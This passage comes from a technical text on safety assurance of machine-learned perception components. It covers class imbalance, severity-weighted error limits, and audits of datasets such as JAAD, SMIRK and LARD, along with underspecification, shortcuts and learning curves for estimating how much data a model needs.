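Developers can also make the correction during training by weighting the classes differently in the loss. Here each image with a stop sign would have a weight of 0.002 and each image without one a weight of 1.998. The priors in the scores then come from the weights instead of the counts, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* explains. But weighting can be ineffective in deep networks trained with many passes through the data, according to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*.

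A simpler remedy is to keep the scores and move the threshold. An uncorrected score of 0.999 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.999 gives the same decisions as correcting the scores and using 0.5. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) warns that if developers make no correction, the classifier will do better on the class they over-sampled, but its overall accuracy will almost always be lower.

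A safety system, however, should weigh errors by how bad they are rather than aim mainly for overall accuracy. If missing a sign is $m$ times as bad as a false detection, the car should act whenever the probability of a sign exceeds $1/(1+m)$. An uncorrected score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.001, so a threshold of 0.5 is right if $m$ is 999. Training on equal classes and using a threshold of 0.5 therefore treats missing an object as worse in exact proportion to the object's rarity, and the hazard analysis would give the same ratio only by coincidence.

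The correction also requires knowing how common stop signs are, which varies from road to road. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* estimates how common each class is from the classifier's own decisions in service. Counting its detections would work badly for rare objects. A classifier that misses 5 per cent of signs and gives false alarms on 1 per cent of other images will report about 11 signs per thousand images when there is only one. The paper therefore also proposes an estimate that allows for the classifier's error rates.

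### Weighting by consequence

Developers could make their judgement about severity explicit by giving the most weight to the classes where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose a car meets 100 stop signs and 20 animal signs in 1,000 miles, and misses 5 per cent of each. If one in 1,000 missed stop signs leads to a collision, but only one in 100,000 missed animal signs does, the missed stop signs cause 500 times as many collisions. Spending equal effort on collecting examples of each sign would then make little sense.

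Paterson and colleagues note that the likelihood and impact of each kind of failure depend on where the system operates and on the platform that carries it. Missing a stop sign may do no harm at an empty junction but kill someone at a busy one, even though the images of the two signs look alike.

In the hazard analysis for SMIRK, a missed pedestrian has very high severity, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there has somewhat lower severity, but the driver cannot counteract it. The developers allow the component to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, but limit false detections to 0.1 per cent per image. If they put the same component into a driverless car, the images would be the same, but nobody could brake after a missed pedestrian, so the priorities might reverse.

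Weights built into a dataset or a training run are hard to change when the context changes. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* describes settling such trade-offs at training time as infeasible for dynamic environments. It lists postponing them until the system is running as an open problem.

Severity also does not determine how many training images a class needs. Stop signs are standard red octagons, so a network may learn them from far fewer examples than it needs for pedestrians, who vary much more. It seems better to use severity to set the permitted error rate for each class, and then use trial models to find the number of training images. The permitted error rate determines the number of test examples more directly, so unequal numbers are better justified there than equal ones. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a network misses at most 1 per cent of stop signs again takes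 299 independent examples with no misses, while a limit of 10 per cent on animal signs takes only 29.

### Why verification data should be unbalanced

The difficult cases that verification data should contain are rare in ordinary data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using high beam in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side, which data representing normal driving are unlikely to include. They therefore consider it undesirable to balance verification data the way developers balance development data, and Paterson and colleagues expect problem cases to be over-represented. York's advice on this has not been entirely consistent, because Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, tell developers to generate verification data with all the desired properties, including balance.

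If difficult conditions are more common in the verification data than in service, the measured failure rate will be higher than the rate in service. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of stop signs in ordinary conditions and 20 per cent in difficult ones. If difficult conditions make up 60 per cent of the verification data, testers will measure a miss rate of 12.8 per cent. If they make up only 2 per cent of driving, the rate on the road will be 2.36 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, the detector would fail verification even though its miss rate on the road is acceptable.

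The measured rate of missed signs can also be too low. This happens if the verification data consist mainly of foggy scenes, which the network handles well, and include few scenes with a low sun, where it often misses signs.

If testers record the condition $c$ in each image, they can measure the failure rate $p_c$ for each condition and weight it by $q_c$, the share of driving in that condition:

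$$p = \sum_c q_c\, p_c = 0.98 \times 2\% + 0.02 \times 20\% = 2.36\%$$

This works only if the images for each condition are a fair sample of that condition. If someone searched for the worst foggy images available, the result for fog applies only to the worst fog. A team that wants to estimate the failure rate in service needs a separate random sample of driving.

Balanced test data also distort measures such as precision, the share of detections that are correct. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of stop signs and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of images without one. On 1,000 images of each kind, 950 of its 960 detections are correct, a precision of 99 per cent. If only one image in a thousand contains a sign, precision falls to about 8.7 per cent. Mean average precision depends on precision, so the requirement for a score of 0.90 is ambiguous unless it also specifies what share of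 the test images contain a stop sign.

### Wildfires seen from orbit

The ACTIONS fire detector has similar problems with rare events. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, apply AMLAS to this neural network, which would run on small satellites and send alerts to the ground. They require "a suitable distribution" of samples for each combination of features such as land type, fire size and cloud, and explain that this need not be an equal distribution because rare classes may require fewer samples. This requirement is more sensible than demanding equal numbers, but almost any dataset would meet it. In their evaluation, they report a good balance but give no counts.

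Far fewer pixels show fire than show none, so the developers included more images with fire in the development data. They also chose a measure that suits unequal classes, the mean intersection over union. If 1 per cent of pixels show fire, a network that labels every pixel as non-fire is correct for 99 per cent of them. Its intersection over union is 0.99 for the non-fire pixels and 0 for the fire pixels, so its mean score is only 0.495.

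Fires are over-represented in training, so false alarms in service are a particular concern. The limit is 52 a month, about the number that NASA's existing fire-alert service produces across the whole United States, although the new satellites would watch only Oregon.

The developers found no false alarms in a test on 1,000 labelled image tiles, each 48 pixels square. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. A satellite frame has as many pixels as 1,435 tiles, so at that rate there would be about four false alarms per frame. The network processes a frame every five seconds, so it would use up the month's allowance in roughly a minute. The developers also counted a false alarm only if a tile's non-fire score fell below 0.99. In a tile without fire, the network could therefore mark 23 of the 2,304 pixels as burning, about two hectares, and still pass.

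Simulated passes over Oregon gave less reassuring results. The team inspected the network's 921 detections by eye and counted 0, 27 and 96 false alarms under generous, moderate and critical rules respectively. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues conclude that the network met the monthly limit under the generous and moderate rules, but the simulation did not represent a month of operation. If the satellites imaged only twice as much in a month as in the simulation, there would be 54 false alarms under the moderate rule.

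An independent team verified the network on images chosen to cover different land types, fire sizes and amounts of cloud, from places including Tokyo, New Zealand and the Canadian prairie. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections, and on only one other image. These results cannot be converted into false alarms per month, because the team selected the images instead of sampling them at random. But Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues concluded from them that the network is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should state this limit. The cause may be inaccurate labels, since the training data sometimes mark intense urban heat as fire. A random sample of Oregon, where cities cover little of the land, might have contained too few urban images to reveal the problem.

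## Checking a dataset against its requirements

A program can check some data requirements just by reading the files. It can check others only if every item carries a trustworthy tag, such as the weather or the distance to the nearest person. For the remaining requirements, people have to look at the data themselves, either by examining a random sample or by judging the dataset as a whole. The factory cart's data might have requirements of all four kinds:

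| Means of checking | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program, from the files alone | Every image measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and every labelled box lies inside its image. | Images can have the right form and useless content. |
| Program, from tags | The development data contain at least 500 images of a person within 3 metres, at night and in rain. | Tags can be wrong or missing. |
| Random sampling | No more than 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. | A small sample gives little information about rare errors. |
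| Judgement | The images are representative of those from the cart's own camera. | Competent reviewers can disagree. |

A team can make many requirements easier to check, mostly by planning before it collects data. If the recording crew logs the weather and time of each session, a program can count in seconds how many images were taken at night in rain. Otherwise, someone has to look through all 42,000 images, or the team has to use an automatic tagger and accept its errors.

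Checking a sample of labels works better when each batch is sampled separately. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose developers give annotators precise instructions and then check a random sample from each batch of labels. Suppose a dataset has 20 equal batches, and one annotator misunderstood the instructions, so 10 per cent of the labels in one batch are wrong and all other labels are correct. Checkers who examine 30 random labels from every batch have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error ($1 - 0.9^{30}$). If they instead draw all 600 labels at random from the whole dataset, the chance is about the same, but they would expect to find only three errors, a rate of 0.5 per cent. The dataset would then seem to meet a limit of 1 per cent, and nobody would notice that all the errors came from one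 batch.

Checks that rely on judgement can also follow a strict procedure. The developers of SMIRK, the emergency-braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, held a formal inspection of the document containing their data requirements. Each reviewer read it alone from an assigned perspective, and then they all met to compare findings. The lead authors then revised the document, and the reviewers who had raised problems checked the corrections.

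The developers also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained, a technique known as capture-recapture. For example, if one reviewer finds 10 problems and another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same, the estimated total is $10 \times 8 / 4 = 20$. The two have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious problems.

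### An audit from 2020

Gauerhof and colleagues' work on the pedestrian crossing includes an early example of a full audit. They trained their detector on JAAD, a public dataset of videos from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. In 2020, Gauerhof and colleagues compared it with their 14 data requirements. They gave no separate verdict on whether every image shows a road from a vehicle's point of view. Their findings on the other 13 were:

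| Requirement | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK types of crossing | No UK locations | Not met |
| People who may use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, little ethnic variety, and no umbrellas or waterproof jackets | Not met |
| Image format like the car's own | Compatible resolution | Met |
| Camera position like the car's own | Slightly lower, with no significant difference | Met |
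| Range of environmental factors | Rain and snow, but no fog, sunset or varied positions of the sun | Not met |
| Range of pedestrians | Various ages, heights and walking speeds, and groups of up to 11, but nobody running | Partly met |
| Range of distances | Most people very close, not beyond 50 metres | Not met |
| Range of occlusion | Some people partly behind gates or cars | Unclear |
| Effects of system failures | No examples | Not met |
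| Three requirements on labels | No information on how anyone checked the boxes | Could not be judged |
| Comparable numbers for each class and feature | Too little information about the numbers | Could not be judged |

The failures are the most convincing results. If the car must drive in fog, a dataset with no fog fails the requirement for "sufficient range" however the phrase is interpreted. But when a dataset contains some examples of a condition, as JAAD does for partly hidden people, the phrase is too vague for an auditor to reach a verdict.

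The result for image format is much weaker. The requirement concerns differences between lenses, but Gauerhof and colleagues compared only resolution in the audit. They mention elsewhere that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras, while the car in their example has a stereo camera.

The images and labels were public, so the auditors could also have sampled a few hundred images and checked their labels for errors, as Penquitt and colleagues later did with KITTI.

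The images come from only five locations, and most of the videos come from one of these, which is a serious weakness. Gauerhof and colleagues report this when they discuss the trained model, but it is missing from the table because none of the 14 requirements covers it. If one had required a minimum number of different crossings, the dataset would have failed it too.

Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that a public dataset like JAAD was not enough for their safety requirements. They suggested recording more crossings in the UK and using generative networks to add missing weather conditions. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2020, but the audit's item-by-item structure is still a good model.

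### Stated ranges in SMIRK

SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. Its developers published the code, the 185-gigabyte dataset and the safety case under an open-source licence. They deliberately limited its operational design domain (ODD) to a rural road on a clear day, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

In the crossing example, a range of 10 to 100 metres replaced the phrase "sufficient range". The simulator records the distance to the pedestrian in every image, so a program can check the dataset against that range. The developers set up automated tests for the existing images and any added later. Some tests are simple, such as checking that each image has the camera's dimensions. Others check distances, positions in the image and the shapes of the labelled boxes. The developers also use the dataset's overall colours as a reference, so that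 a batch of night images would stand out.

Precise wording also lets outsiders find mistakes. The data must include pedestrians at every pace "from standing still up to running at 15km/h". But the developers' data generation log lists only speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second (3.6 to 14.4 km/h), and each pedestrian moves at a constant speed, so according to the log, the dataset has no pedestrians standing still.

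The developers still count this requirement as met. They cite the varied shapes of the labelled boxes, which suggest that people are moving their arms and legs in different ways. That is reasonable evidence of walking and running, but not of standing. SMIRK did brake for stationary pedestrians in later tests, so the gap may be harmless. But with the requirement's original wording, nobody could have identified the gap as a failure.

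The requirement to include all types of pedestrian in the ODD has a different problem. The full dataset contains all eight of the simulator's human figures. However, the developers put different figures in each of AMLAS's three datasets:

| Dataset | Figures |
|---|---|
| Development | A man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual, a man in business clothes |
| Internal test | A woman in casual clothes, a man in business casual |
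| Verification | A woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker |

The combined data meet the requirement, but the development data do not, because they contain no children or construction workers. The developers had a good reason to keep each figure in only one dataset, since there were so few that mixing them would have meant testing the model on figures already used to develop it. But this split meant that no single dataset could contain every figure. The developers should have stated which data the requirement applied to, and explained why the model could be expected to recognise children without being trained on any.

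Some requirements are also still vague. The data must contain "different levels of occlusion" and "a range of examples" of system failures, so a handful of images might satisfy either requirement. Since the ODD has no other objects that could hide a pedestrian, the developers counted pedestrians as occluded in their tests when they touched the edge of the image. Such pedestrians appear in 778 of the 139,526 internal test images, or less than 0.6 per cent. The generation log records variations in the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and position, but no sensor faults.

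#### Checking relevance, accuracy and balance

The developers checked relevance by reviewing the code that generates the images. For accuracy, they relied on the simulator, which identifies exactly which pixels belong to the pedestrian. They also inspected a sample of the data by hand for both properties.

Exact labels can be unhelpful. In one image, a single pixel of the pedestrian is probably visible below an arm, and the labelled box stretches down to include it. The detector drew a much smaller box around the clearly visible part. The intersection over union of the two boxes was 0.3, which counts as a false detection. The label is probably correct to the pixel, but an assessor might prefer the detector's box.

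For balance, the developers compared the dataset with Swedish population and accident figures:

| Group | Population | Accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men aged 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women aged 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

According to the paper, the dataset's shares of men, women and children were chosen to resemble those in fatal accidents, and the share of women was then increased for fairness. But any dataset that uses four men, three women and one boy equally often will have exactly these shares. The comparison also depends on which accidents are counted. Children appear in the dataset about as often as in fatal accidents, but less than half as often as in all accidents.

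### Negative examples from a simulator

A pedestrian detector also has to learn what is not a pedestrian. A camera on a real road records many negative examples without anyone planning them, including bins, signs, bushes and shadows, but a simulated scene contains only what someone has put there. The SMIRK developers found that their scenes hardly varied apart from the moving clouds, and so provided few useful negative examples.

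They therefore added images without pedestrians, which make up about 2 per cent of the development data. Most of these images are empty, and the others, 0.23 per cent of the development data, show a cylinder. Experiments showed that the detector needed the cylinder images to learn to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes.

A program can easily check the requirement for both positive and negative examples, but a dataset whose only negative example is one image of a cylinder would pass. A stronger requirement might list objects that a car could meet on a Swedish country road, such as postboxes, road signs and deer, and set a minimum number of images for each, though it would still omit anything its writers forgot. The SMIRK developers consider how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question.

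### From landing geometry to image requirements

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset for training networks to find a runway in images from an approaching aircraft. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show how to turn limits on the whole system into requirements on images.

They start with a "landing approach cone", which specifies where the aircraft may be and which way it may point:

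| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Sideways path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

They then simplify the task by requiring the aircraft to be in the cone of only one runway, which must be fully visible and have the usual stripes at its start.

The next step is to project the runway into the image, using the aircraft's position and orientation and the camera's focal length. The result shows where the runway can appear, how large it can be and what shape it can have. For example, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and images 1,024 pixels wide has a focal length of about 887 pixels. A runway 45 metres wide and 6 kilometres away would then be

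$$\frac{887 \times 45}{6000} \approx 6.7 \text{ pixels}$$

wide. A limit on the system, the greatest distance at which it must work, has become a property that someone can measure in an image.

Cappi and colleagues also ask experts how people recognise runways, because geometry does not determine what else should be in the picture. People rely mainly on the four-sided outline, the clear edges and the main markings. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but a detector should still work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. These features suggest what the dataset needs to vary. Which features matter depends on distance, because the markings that distinguish a runway from a stretch of motorway may be invisible from several kilometres away.

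#### What the checks found

Cappi and colleagues then define four data quality requirements and check the dataset against them:

| Requirement | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the images is suitable. | Comparison of synthetic images with real ones | Left to future work |
| The data cover the ODD. | Plots of aircraft positions and a world map of airports | Positions span the cone, and airports come from around the world |
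| The data are representative. | Plots comparing runway positions, shapes, sizes and distances in the training and test images | Broadly similar, but few runways that fill much of the image |
| The labels are accurate. | Reasoning about the software that calculates the runway's corners | Accepted as precise |

The requirements are described as verifiable, but their wording contains no numerical limits. For example, the completeness requirement is that "guarantees should be provided" about coverage. The plots are informative, but a reader has to decide whether they look good enough. Most of the checks therefore rely on human judgement, although a program could have done much of the checking using the position tags on each synthetic image.

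The check on representativeness has another weakness. Cappi and colleagues compare the training images with the test images, which they assume faithfully represent the ODD. If both sets had too few images taken close to the runway, the comparison would not reveal the shortage.

Cappi and colleagues restricted the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which generated the synthetic images, cannot produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. This restriction is honest, and they later added a flight simulator that removes the need for it. But fitting the ODD to the tools, like inferring it from the data, makes a completeness check easier to pass.

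#### A second look at LARD

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, later used the position tags to check each image. In the training set, only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64 per cent) were inside the landing cone. Cappi and colleagues' plot shows that the images reach all parts of the cone, but it is hard to tell from the plot how many lie outside. Dario and colleagues treat the mismatch as a sign of how hard it is to apply one definition of the ODD consistently. They could not check weather or lighting because the dataset has no tags for them.

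They also split the remaining images by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar to use for both training and validation. All 7,868 images come from 27 runways, an average of 291 each. The synthetic test set has fewer images (2,212) but shows more runways (79). It would therefore compare better with the training set under a requirement based on the number of runways than under one based on the number of images.

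Several of LARD's creators have since published a second version. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) criticise the first for including unrealistic landings and for covering only airports with a single runway, because airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic. The first dataset could have met all its requirements and still been unsuitable for most airline landings.

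The new version labels each runway according to whether the aircraft is inside its cone, slightly outside it or further away. A program can use these labels to select or count images. However, the labels' accuracy depends on the coordinates used to assign them. Bougacha and colleagues found that a runway's apparent position varies slightly between sources of imagery, so the same aircraft position can be inside the cone in one source and outside it in another.

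Inaccurate coordinates also shift the labelled corners. The public database that Bougacha and colleagues started from usually has errors of a few metres. With the 60-degree camera, an error of 3 metres moves a corner by less than half a pixel from 6 kilometres away, but by about 9.5 pixels from 280 metres. Software that projects coordinates perfectly will still misplace a corner if its coordinates are wrong, so Cappi and colleagues' reasoning about the software does not show that the labels are accurate.

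Bougacha and colleagues corrected the coordinates by training a second network to find the stripes at the start of each runway. This should help, but that network's errors now affect the labels, so someone still needs to check a sample of the labels.

Cleaning the data can create new gaps. About 980 runways, with 30 images each from five sources, should have given 147,000 images, but only about 110,000 remained after quality control. The rejected images included some with viewpoints inside hillsides and some with missing runway markings. Such losses are unlikely to be spread evenly over the world's airports, so a team should repeat its completeness check after cleaning.

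### Software tests for dataset requirements

Abbaspour and colleagues borrow four methods from software testing. In the simplest, reviewers check whether each requirement is clear, singular, consistent, feasible and verifiable, and whether it has a documented source. The other three produce test cases.

Equivalence classes are groups of inputs that a program should treat alike, so a tester needs to try only a few from each. Abbaspour and colleagues apply this idea to their requirement for at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. The dataset passes if it has at least 10,000 images and every one has an annotation. In their test cases, datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 annotated images pass. Datasets of 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 fail, as does one with 11,000 images, only 9,500 of them annotated.

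These cases test the program that checks the dataset, not the dataset itself, which has only one size. They don't test the program very well, because six of the seven cover just two classes and none is close to 10,000. If a programmer typed 10,500 instead of 10,000, the program would still give the right answer in every case. Cases with 9,999 and 10,000 images would expose the error.

The requirement has more serious problems than the program does. A dataset of 10,000 copies of one annotated image would pass, as would 10,000 consecutive frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera, which would cover less than six minutes of driving. Reviewers in the case study are supposed to confirm that the requirement is singular and unambiguous, but it combines an image count with a rule about annotation. It is also unclear whether 10,000 is the total for both datasets or the minimum for each.

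A better version could limit repetition by requiring images from at least 500 places, with no more than 20 from each counting towards the 10,000. A program could check this if every image had a location tag. It could also look for near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes little. Abbaspour and colleagues mention using this technique to find training images that reappear in the test data. Even this version would allow 10,000 images of empty roads, so the team would still need requirements on content.

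#### Values at the limit

Boundary tests use values at a limit and just above and below it. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a requirement to include annotated pedestrians who are no more than 70 per cent hidden. In their test cases, values of 69.8, 69.9 and 70.0 per cent pass, and 70.1 and 70.2 fail.

Differences as small as 0.1 per cent make sense in a computer program, but they are too fine for measuring occlusion. If an adult is 47 pixels tall and 14 pixels wide, the box around them contains 658 pixels, so 0.1 per cent of it is less than one pixel. Annotators also have to guess the outline of any hidden parts. A requirement with a tolerance, or with a few broad levels of occlusion, would be more realistic.

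In another test case, an annotator wrongly recorded an occlusion of 70.0 per cent. This annotation should fail, but a program that checks only the number cannot distinguish it from a correct annotation of 70.0, which should pass. Someone has to measure the occlusion again, so this part of the requirement should be checked by sampling.

The requirement also has no lower limit, so a dataset containing only fully visible pedestrians would pass, although it would teach the model nothing about partly hidden ones. The requirement does not specify what annotators should do with someone who is 80 per cent hidden.

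Error guessing, the remaining method, relies on engineers' experience of what tends to go wrong. For example, vision systems can mistake shadows for obstacles, so a team might collect or simulate scenes with strong shadows and add them to the test data. Like the guidewords in a HAZOP, error guessing is more useful for finding missing requirements than for checking existing ones. It could have helped with the 10,000 images, since people who have worked with video know how similar neighbouring frames are.

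### Why training data are hard to specify

Interviews with practitioners suggest that the weak wording in these examples has causes beyond carelessness. In *An Empirical Investigation of Challenges of Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors for Critical Software with Machine Learning* (2024), Heyn and colleagues identified 17 challenges from interviews with ten people who develop ML models for critical applications. The groups of challenges include missing guidelines for selecting data and unclear design domains. If a team doesn't know exactly where its system will operate, it can't replace "sufficient range" with numbers.

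The 20 experts whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed described similar difficulties with labelling rules. Abbaspour and colleagues make the related point that concepts such as road objects and traffic signals lack precise definitions. A program can count the pedestrians in a dataset only after people have agreed on a definition of "pedestrian".

These difficulties are a good reason to look at some data before finalising the requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues recommend using public datasets for this, even though JAAD failed their audit. Someone who noticed that most of JAAD's videos came from one place could have added a minimum number of locations to the requirements before collecting new data. The SMIRK developers likewise found that building a prototype first sped up their later safety work.

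## Whether meeting the data requirements is enough

Suppose the factory cart's dataset passes every check. To conclude from this that the person detector is safe, the team has to rely on four premises:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The ML safety requirements capture what the system's safety requirements demand of the model. | Expert review, and simulation of a system whose model only just meets them |
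| The data requirements capture what the ML safety requirements demand of the data. | A justification for each condition and each number |
| The dataset meets the data requirements. | Counts, samples and reviews |
| Training on such a dataset yields a model that meets the ML safety requirements. | Tests of models trained on it |

If an assessor is 90 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true. The derivations for stop signs and lane markings left gaps in the premise about ML safety requirements. Audits like the one of JAAD can test whether a dataset meets its requirements. The premises about training and about the content of the data requirements are harder to support.

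### Why a good dataset makes a safe model only possible

Paterson and colleagues claim only that sufficient data make a satisfactory model possible, so AMLAS does not rely on the stronger premise about training. Taken literally, their claim is almost empty, because a team can develop a satisfactory model whatever its own dataset contains if a supplier sells pretrained weights that already detect people well enough. The claim is more useful if it means that the team's usual training methods have a good chance of success with these data.

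A team can't promise more than that before training, because it might choose too small a network or stop training too early, and no data requirement would prevent either mistake. Even competent training has a problem called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

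Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. In the best-known demonstration of underspecification, from the 2020 paper, researchers trained a ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times with different seeds. The resulting classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on corrupted ones. Networks trained on photographs of the retina also performed differently from one another when tested on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

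For the cart, two training runs on the same images might produce detectors that each miss 10 of the 1,000 people in the internal test data. If nobody in the test data has an umbrella, one detector might later miss 2 of the first 100 people with umbrellas, and the other 40. Both detectors' training data meets the same requirements, so meeting them cannot guarantee that the team gets the better detector.

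Recent results suggest that the variation across seeds can be far larger for some safety properties than for accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) concerns certified robustness, which means proof that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. Across only 10 seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent, and the best and worst networks were 83 per cent apart. An earlier study of 50 seeds found a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent in accuracy and a gap of 0.5 per cent between the best and worst networks.

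Paterson and colleagues propose proofs of this kind for their stop-sign detector, to show that fog below a certain level cannot cause a misclassification in any of the verification images. Such a proof applies to only one set of weights, so if the team retrains the detector on the same data with a new seed, it has to repeat the proof, and the result may be much worse.

Picking the best of many training runs helps only if the best network on one test set is also among the best on another. For certified robustness, the correlation between two test sets was 96.3 per cent in one case and 45.5 per cent in another. An earlier study of ordinary accuracy found a correlation of only 3.1 per cent. In the stop-sign example, several of the trained models meet the requirements, and comparing their misses and false detections can't show how they differ in conditions missing from the test data.

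A team could still make a stronger claim than that success is possible, and test it. It could fix its training procedure, run it with 10 different seeds, and count how many of the models meet the ML safety requirements on the internal test data. If all 10 do, the team can be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of such runs would succeed ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). The claim would not cover untested conditions, but an assessor could at least refute it.

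### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the data but isn't the reason for it. For example, the cart's detector could learn to look for the reflective strips on the guards' jackets instead of looking for people.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) documents a shortcut in a driving model trained in the CARLA simulator. When the researchers moved a construction obstacle to the opposite lane, or to the right of the car's own lane, the model still reacted as if the obstacle were in its way. The model was responding to the traffic cones behind each construction site and ignoring the main traffic warning. When the researchers removed the cones, it did not react to the obstacle.

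The researchers attribute the effect to the lack of variety in CARLA's obstacles and think that training on a wider range would probably reduce it. This is a sensible data requirement, but it would be hard to write in advance. If every construction site in the simulator has cones, a dataset in which every construction site has cones is complete for that simulator, and its labels can be perfectly accurate. Someone has to suspect that the cones matter before adding "construction sites without cones" to a list of conditions.

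Testing may not reveal a shortcut either, if the test data come from the same source. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes AD-MLP, a simple planner that uses the car's own motion, its past path and a navigation command, but does not perceive the traffic. It scored competitively on nuScenes, where testers compare a planner's proposed path with the recorded one, but failed on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive's makers attribute the difference to their benchmark's smaller share of straight driving.

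A requirement on the proportion of turns in the test data could therefore have exposed AD-MLP. Developers can also test a component by removing the input it should depend on. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), the usual nuScenes scores change little when researchers remove a planner's perception input, so a good score is weak evidence of what the planner relies on. The cart's developers could paint the people out of their test images and see whether the detector still reports them. They could also paint out only the reflective strips.

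The National Academies note that developers who anticipate a false correlation can design the training data to break it. They would like a guarantee that every relationship a model learns in a safety-critical system has a causal basis. Methods that aim for this often need controlled interventions that may be difficult to arrange, such as photographing the same person in the same place with and without the jacket. Tools that highlight the image regions behind an answer can help developers find shortcuts, but they take a lot of work to use. The National Academies therefore list practical ways to prevent or detect shortcuts as a research gap.

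### Where the numbers come from

Underspecification would be a problem even with ideal data requirements. Real ones also contain numbers that somebody had to choose, such as the 500 images of people at night in rain.

Experts are often good at naming conditions the data should cover. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, give the example of pedestrians pushing bicycles, who had caused earlier systems to fail. Those failures are an excellent reason to require images of such pedestrians, but the resulting requirement is for "sufficient samples", and the evidence is an analysis showing that the group is not under-represented. An expert has no obvious way to know whether a particular network needs 200 such images or 2,000.

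#### Pilot training

The cart's developers could instead add night images until the miss rate of their trial models levels off, but they would have to separate the effect of the extra images from that of the random seed.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied a similar problem in medical imaging, where researchers often report that one method beats another. In the reproducibility studies they collected, scores varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. They also simulated comparisons with a standard deviation of 1 point. A difference of about 1 point between two methods was likely to produce a false claim however large the test set, and researchers needed a difference of more than 3 points to be confident.

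The same reasoning applies to comparing two dataset sizes. If the miss rate has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, the developers would need about eight training runs at each size for a 1-point difference to equal two standard errors ($\sqrt{1/8 + 1/8} = 0.5$), even if they could measure each model's miss rate perfectly. Sanchez and colleagues took their figures from datasets of only a few hundred samples, and they expect less variation with larger test sets. But they warn that the variation may remain substantial within subgroups, and most data requirements for particular conditions concern subgroups.

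The miss rate may also level off above the required rate. If it settles at 3 per cent and the requirement is 1 per cent, the developers have learned that more images of the same kind won't help, but they still don't know what would.

#### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the number of training examples. Developers can fit a formula to results from a small dataset and extrapolate to the error rate they need. A common choice is a power law, in which the miss rate with $n$ images is

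$$m(n) = a\,n^{-b}$$

Suppose the detector misses 4 per cent of people after training on 500 night images, and the permitted rate is 1 per cent. The number of images the developers need depends on the result with 1,000 images:

| Miss rate with 1,000 images | Images needed to reach 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 2.8% | 7,400 |
| 3.0% | 14,100 |
| 3.2% | 37,100 |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in either direction changes the estimated amount of data needed by a factor of two or more. Measuring a miss rate of 3 per cent with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points would take about 7,300 independent test images, far more than the pilot used for training. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) also warns that a small error in predicted accuracy can become a large error in the estimated amount of data.

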